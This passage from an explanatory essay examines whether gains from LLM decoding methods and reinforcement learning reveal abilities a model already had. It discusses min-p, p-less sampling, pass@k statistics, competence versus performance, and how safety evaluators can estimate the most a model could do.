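Newer methods treat min-p as a baseline to beat. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, describe it as more robust than earlier cutoffs at high temperatures but sensitive to the chosen fraction. Their own method has no fraction to choose. After applying the temperature, it keeps every token whose probability is at least

$$\sum_v p(v)^2$$

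This is the probability that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. In the farmer example from the start, the probabilities of 0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 give a threshold of 0.30, so only "12" remains and the choice is the same as with greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, the threshold falls to 0.23 and "The" also remains. Min-p at 0.1 would keep all five tokens.

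Tan and colleagues report that p-less sampling consistently beats the alternatives on three models at temperatures from 0.5 to 2. Schaeffer argues that the baselines again got too little tuning. On GSM8K with Llama-2-7B, p-less sampling scored 0.267 on the paper's combined measure of accuracy across temperatures. Top-p scored 0.264 with a cutoff of 0.4, which keeps only the top token whenever that token has a probability of at least 40%. P-less sampling may still be convenient because it needs no tuning, but most of its accuracy advantage in this test came from comparing it with looser cutoffs.

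*Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that top-k, top-p and min-p are all very sensitive to temperature, and proposes a cutoff that depends on how quickly the sorted logits fall. The paper proves that this cutoff keeps the same tokens at any temperature, and its tests on reasoning and creative writing show steady results even at extreme temperatures. Applying min-p before the temperature would also keep the same tokens at every temperature, so a fair comparison should include that version.

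The dispute also affects research on why language models give such similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a best-paper award at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, used min-p to try to increase variety. 81% of response pairs still had a similarity score above 0.7, and the study concluded that a general solution has to come from training. Schaeffer objects that nobody had shown that min-p increases variety, so the experiment doesn't show whether another decoding algorithm could.

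## When a decoding gain shows an ability the model already had

Tuning two decoding algorithms equally can show that one beats the other, but not where the extra correct answers come from. People who credit the model usually argue that its weights hold everything it has learned, and that a decoding algorithm doesn't change those weights. They conclude that if the model solves more problems with a new algorithm, it must have been able to solve them already.

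### The argument from unchanged weights

The random text generator with a perfect checker shows the flaw in this argument. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and exactly one 20-token program passes the tests, each 20-token try has a probability of $10^{-100}$ of being that program. With enough tries, the generator will write the program without having been changed, but it still can't program.

The argument does support the weaker conclusion that the model gave the correct solution a probability above zero. But this is true of every model and every text, because the exponentials that turn logits into probabilities are never zero. The claim that a solution was "already in the model's distribution" is therefore informative only if it includes how probable the solution was. Yue and colleagues indicate this by reporting that their base models found correct solutions within 128 or 1,024 tries,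 which is few enough to run in practice.

Information theory offers a rough way to divide the credit. Learning that an event of probability $p$ has happened supplies $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information, so this is what a checker contributes when it picks out a success:

| | Chance of success per try | Supplied by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, 20-token program | $10^{-100}$ | 332 bits |
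| Model that succeeds once in 256 tries | 0.4% | 8 bits |
| Model that succeeds once in 50 tries | 2% | 5.6 bits |
| Model that succeeds every second time | 50% | 1 bit |

By this count, a model that succeeds once in 256 tries supplies 324 of the 332 bits itself. The count is crude because it treats all bits alike, and the missing eight could be the one idea the problem is meant to test. Still, it puts the model much closer to a competent one than to the random generator.

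### Producing answers and choosing between them

A decoding method can improve a score by producing better candidate answers or by choosing better among them. Let $B$ be the baseline accuracy, $C$ the average accuracy of the method's candidates, and $S$ its final score. Picking a candidate at random would score $C$, so the gain splits into two parts:

$$S - B = \underbrace{(C - B)}_{\text{producing}} + \underbrace{(S - C)}_{\text{choosing}}$$

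A forced opening yields a single answer, so its whole gain comes from producing. An ordinary majority vote uses the same samples as the baseline, so its whole gain comes from choosing. The results of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four years of AIME, show how much a vote can miss:

| | Average answer | Majority vote over 16 | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
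| Base model | 10.0% | 16.7% | 30.0% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% | 25.8% | 40.0% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.4% | 24.2% | 43.3% |

Selecting answers with a checker that has access to the correct ones would raise the base model's score by 20 points, and voting raises it by a third of that. The hybrid with borrowed tokens solves the most problems at least once, but it scores lower than the RL-trained model when each model's answers are chosen by vote.

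Gains from generation and gains from selection are harder to separate when a method selects among partial answers during generation. Power-SMC drops weak partial answers and copies strong ones, so the average accuracy of its finished answers already reflects some selection. Separating the two effects requires a run with the copying turned off.

Selection rules also differ in how much they bring in from outside the model. This table runs roughly from the least to the most:

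| What does the selecting | What comes from outside | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | Where in the text to find the answer | Chain-of-thought decoding |
| Agreement between samples | When two answers count as the same | Majority vote |
| Settings tuned on known answers | A few bits for the whole benchmark | DoLa's range of layers |
| A trained classifier | Labels for a set of training problems | ThoughtProbe |
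| A second, better-trained model | Its choices throughout the solution | Borrowed tokens |
| A checker that knows the answer | The answer to every problem | Pass@k |

Tuning adds little information. Choosing the best of 18 settings adds at most $\log_2 18$, or about 4.2 bits, for an entire benchmark, which is too little to contain the solutions to hundreds of problems. A checker that picks one of 256 answers to each of 500 problems can add up to 8 bits per problem, or 4,000 in total. But tuning can still raise a score for the wrong reason. On the image questions, a single number that made "yes" more likely raised accuracy.

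A second model's place in this ranking depends on what it can do by itself, so the small, weak model in contrastive decoding belongs much higher than an RL-trained model that supplies tokens.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists have a similar problem with infants and animals, which may know more than they show. They therefore distinguish competence, which is underlying knowledge, from performance, which is behavior on a test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this distinction to machines. Infants drop their toys, but this could be because they control their hands poorly rather than because they know nothing about gravity. When researchers showed infants puppet shows, they stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they evidently expected objects to fall.

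Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers arranged for people to raise a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky and teach him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because signing removed the vocal obstacle, Firestone considers it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

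By this standard, a new decoding algorithm is a fair condition if it removes an obstacle without doing part of the task. Sign language gave Nim a way to express sentences without supplying any. Forcing Olmo-3-7B to begin with "Okay" is similar, since the word carries no information about the problem. Borrowing 250 tokens from an RL-trained model is closer to doing part of the task, as a fluent signer would by moving Nim's hands at the difficult points.

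But it is hard to say what counts as an obstacle. Greedy decoding starts with a bare number because the weights make that token the most probable, so the fault is arguably in the model. A student who can do every calculation but never thinks to write one down lacks part of the ability to solve word problems. If competence includes knowing when to reason, then even starting the answer with "Okay" supplies a small part of that competence.

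One of Firestone's examples applies the idea very broadly. Image classifiers that relied on texture would label a cat with elephant skin "elephant". After researchers trained them on images where texture was useless, they relied on shape, and Firestone concludes that they could have done so before. But retraining shows what a type of network can learn, not what the original weights could do. Decoding experiments are a stricter test because they leave the weights unchanged.

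*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as the computational capacity to succeed under ideal conditions. It discusses experiments on whether models know that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". Models often do worse when asked which sentence is better than when judged by the probabilities they assign to the two. Answering the question requires an explicit judgment about grammar, which Millière and Rathkopf call an auxiliary demand because it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested.

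The same test works for decoding. A model may fail a math problem because it repeats itself endlessly, reaches the length limit or happens to sample a very unlikely token. These failures have little to do with mathematical ability, so an algorithm that prevents them is a fair condition for testing that ability. But deciding when to check for double counting is part of mathematical ability, so a second model that makes this decision contributes to the solution.

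Millière and Rathkopf also treat too little computation as an auxiliary cause of failure. Their example is Huginn, the looped model from the LoopCD experiments. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger jars because the (blank) were too big. After a few passes through its loop, the model ranked "jars" higher, and after more passes it ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that the model already had the competence and lacked only the computation to express it.

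However, "ideal conditions" have no obvious limit. Millière and Rathkopf point out that, in theory, each extra decoding step expands what a model can compute, so a model that writes 5,000 tokens is a more powerful system than the same model answering immediately. Running 256 tries and a checker also adds computation. The definition seems to need another rule, perhaps that the model itself must produce and use the intermediate results.

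### Abilities that need the right conditions

Another philosophical tradition holds that people can do something if they would succeed when they tried. Philosophers who have adapted this idea to language models treat the decoding algorithm as a background condition, like the lighting in a room, and not as part of the model. On this view, a model has an ability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. One way to test for an attempt is to change the question. In the farmer example, the answer should change if the farmer sells six sheep, but stay the same if the sheep are replaced with goats.

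This account rightly excludes the random generator, whose output doesn't depend on the question, and a general push towards "yes" on image questions, which occurs whether or not the object is there. But it credits models too readily for results achieved with outside help. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen3-4B scores 71.1% by itself and 85.3% with borrowed tokens, compared with 84.4% for the RL-trained model. With that help, the base model solves the problems fairly reliably, so it would get the credit unless the model and the source of the tokens together count as a different system, which the account leaves largely to convention.

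Glass is fragile even if it never breaks. Philosophers call such properties dispositions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nothing in an object's actual behavior seems necessary for having them. A latent ability would be a disposition in this sense. One difficulty is that almost anything breaks under some conditions. Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* discusses Manley and Wasserman's answer, which links a disposition to a suitable proportion of a set of precise conditionals. On this view, glass is fragile because it would break in enough of the specified cases.

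One could measure a language model's ability by the proportion of decoding settings under which it solves a problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves school problems after almost any first token, so its ability is robust. A model that succeeds after one opening in 500 has the ability only in the weak sense that a steel beam is fragile. However, there is no natural set of settings to count. Adding 1,000 temperatures at which every model writes nonsense would lower the proportion without changing the model.

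Two machine-learning papers use thresholds to decide whether a model already has an ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if average performance is well above a baseline and survives small changes to the question and the prompt. A capability is latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a minimum probability of success on each problem, to exclude lucky guesses. With a threshold, people at least have to state how probable success was. But someone has to choose the threshold, and that choice determines whether a model that solves a problem in 2% of tries counts as able to solve it.

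### The dispute over reinforcement learning

The question of what a model could already do has caused the most argument in research on reinforcement learning (RL). Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after RL training. The RL-trained models did better with a single try, but the original models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, the base version of a 32B model solved about 9% more than the RL-trained version in 128 tries.

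Reinforcement learning also seemed to narrow the range of problems a model could solve. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the base model had solved nearly all the problems the RL-trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more frequent and adds no fundamentally new ones. By contrast, a 7B model trained by distillation, which uses the written reasoning of a stronger model, solved clearly more problems than its base model however many tries they both got.

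An obvious objection is that many tries reward lucky guesses. On AIME, a program that picks numbers from 0 to 999 at random would solve 23% of the problems in 256 tries and 64% in 1,024. The next table sets such a program beside the Qwen3-4B results from *What RL Brings to Reasoning*:

| Tries per AIME problem | Base model | RL-trained model | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 0.1% |
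| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 6.2% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 12.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 22.6% |

The base model catches up mostly at the end, gaining 9.1 points between 128 and 256 tries while the RL-trained model gains 4.3. Picking random numbers from 0 to 999 for the problems the base model hadn't yet solved would have gained 5.7 points. Real guesses are not spread evenly over that range, but luck could explain a good part of the base model's late gains. The base model's guesses are also more varied, with 9.4 different final answers in 16 responses versus 8.0 for the RL-trained model.

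Yue and colleagues have some evidence against luck as the main explanation. When they read solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems, the RL-trained model had at least one sound solution for 23 of 25, which was no better than the base model. The pattern also appeared in programming, where lucky guesses are rare, though the starting models there had already had further training beyond the base model. Raising the RL-trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's didn't close the gap.

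Their claim that the base model already contains the RL-trained model's reasoning is less well supported, because it rests partly on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict, averaged over all its tokens. On two AIME problems, the base model could predict the RL-trained model's solutions as easily as the more predictable of its own. But perplexity can stay low even when the base model is very unlikely to choose a few decisive tokens. Suppose the base model gives every token in a 500-token solution a probability of 0.9. If five of those probabilities fall to 0.001, perplexity rises only from 1.11 to 1.19, although the whole solution becomes about 600 trillion times less probable. The experiment with borrowed tokens suggests that such decisive tokens exist, since replacing 4% of the tokens gave most of the benefit of training.

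Pass@256 also can't distinguish problems a model will never solve from ones it rarely solves. One success in 256 tries is compatible with a true success rate from 0.01% to 2.2% (a 95% confidence interval), and no successes with a rate of up to about 1.2%. A problem counted as solved may therefore be harder for the model than one counted as unsolved. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* makes the related point that a limited number of tries can't identify everything a model can generate.

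Other researchers disagree with Yue and colleagues. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, and Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn new skills by combining old ones. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* cites both papers on the debate. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disagrees with Yue and colleagues, in its case about training that follows a curriculum. These positions are compatible with Yue and colleagues' measurements, which cover only particular training runs.

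Some of the best evidence for latent ability comes from training that contains almost no information about mathematics. Talwar and colleagues cite one study in which rewards weakly or even negatively related to correctness still improved mathematical reasoning, and another in which training on a single problem gave most of the gain that usually takes thousands of problems. Such training can't have taught the models much mathematics, so it must have drawn on what they already knew. Longer training with accurate rewards may still add something useful, as the experiment with borrowed tokens suggests.

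### What each control can show

Several kinds of control have helped to explain decoding gains, and each rules out something different:

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Equal computation | That more tries or longer answers explain the gain | Whether outside information did the choosing |
| Equal tuning | That the winner had more chances to be lucky | Where a real gain comes from |
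| An irrelevant substitute | That the method works for the stated reason, if the substitute does as well | Whether both methods correct the same answers |
| The set of problems solved | That the method finds many new solutions, if the set doesn't grow | Lucky guesses, and problems that need more tries |
| An edit to the training data | That the decoding algorithm created the behavior | Whether other models learned it in the same way |

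Comparing two decoding methods at equal computation can be difficult, because one may generate far more tokens in the same number of tries or run a second model.

Comparing sets of solved problems works best when it counts both the problems gained and the problems lost. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B solved two problems only with power sampling and ten only with ordinary sampling. If either method were equally likely to be the one that solved each of these 12 problems, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, which is modest evidence that power sampling lost some solutions.

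Only editing the training data, as in the "chicken" experiment, changes the supposed cause directly. But this requires the original training text and enough computing power to repeat part of the training. For most commercial models, only the developer has both.

### Estimating the most a model could do

Safety evaluators often need to know the most that anyone could do with a model. For this purpose, it matters less whether an ability came from the weights or from the search. If a model and a checker together can break into a computer network, the danger is the same either way. Evaluators should then test the model with any helper that a real user could get, including a second model.

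The number of tries an evaluation should allow depends on whether the user can recognize success. An intruder can see whether an attack worked, so pass@k with a large $k$ is a sensible measure. At 10 cents per try and a success rate of one in 250, a success costs $25 on average. Someone who needs advice but can't judge it gets no benefit from one correct answer among 250, so pass@1 or a majority vote is more realistic.

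Repeated failures are also limited evidence that a model lacks an ability. To be 95% confident that a model's success rate on a task is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 failures in a row. But the result applies only to the prompt and decoding algorithm used in the test, and an opening that nobody tried might work better. A measured score is therefore a lower limit on what the model could do. To avoid reporting a score that was highest by luck, evaluators can tune many methods on one set of problems and then test the best of them on another.

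A base model's pass@256 gives a rough idea of how much room is left for better methods. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and each left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Some of that gap may be luck, and nobody has shown that any method could close it. But a model that solves a dangerous task in 2% of tries deserves more concern than one that never solves it, because a short opening or a little training might turn rare successes into regular ones.

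An evaluator's access to the model limits which methods are available:

| Access to the model | Methods it allows |
|---|---|
| Text only | Instructions, majority votes, many tries with a checker |
| Temperature setting | Less random single answers, more varied repeated tries |
| Writing the start of the response | Forced openings |
| Probabilities of the tokens written | Picking the most probable of several finished answers |
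| All next-token probabilities, and control of each choice | First-token branching, two-model contrastive decoding, borrowed tokens, Power-SMC |
| Hidden states | Layer contrast, probes, trained classifiers |

An evaluator who sees only text can't try most of the methods in this table. That may be acceptable for a commercial model whose users have no more access than the evaluator, but not for a model with downloadable weights, because anyone who downloads it can use all these methods.
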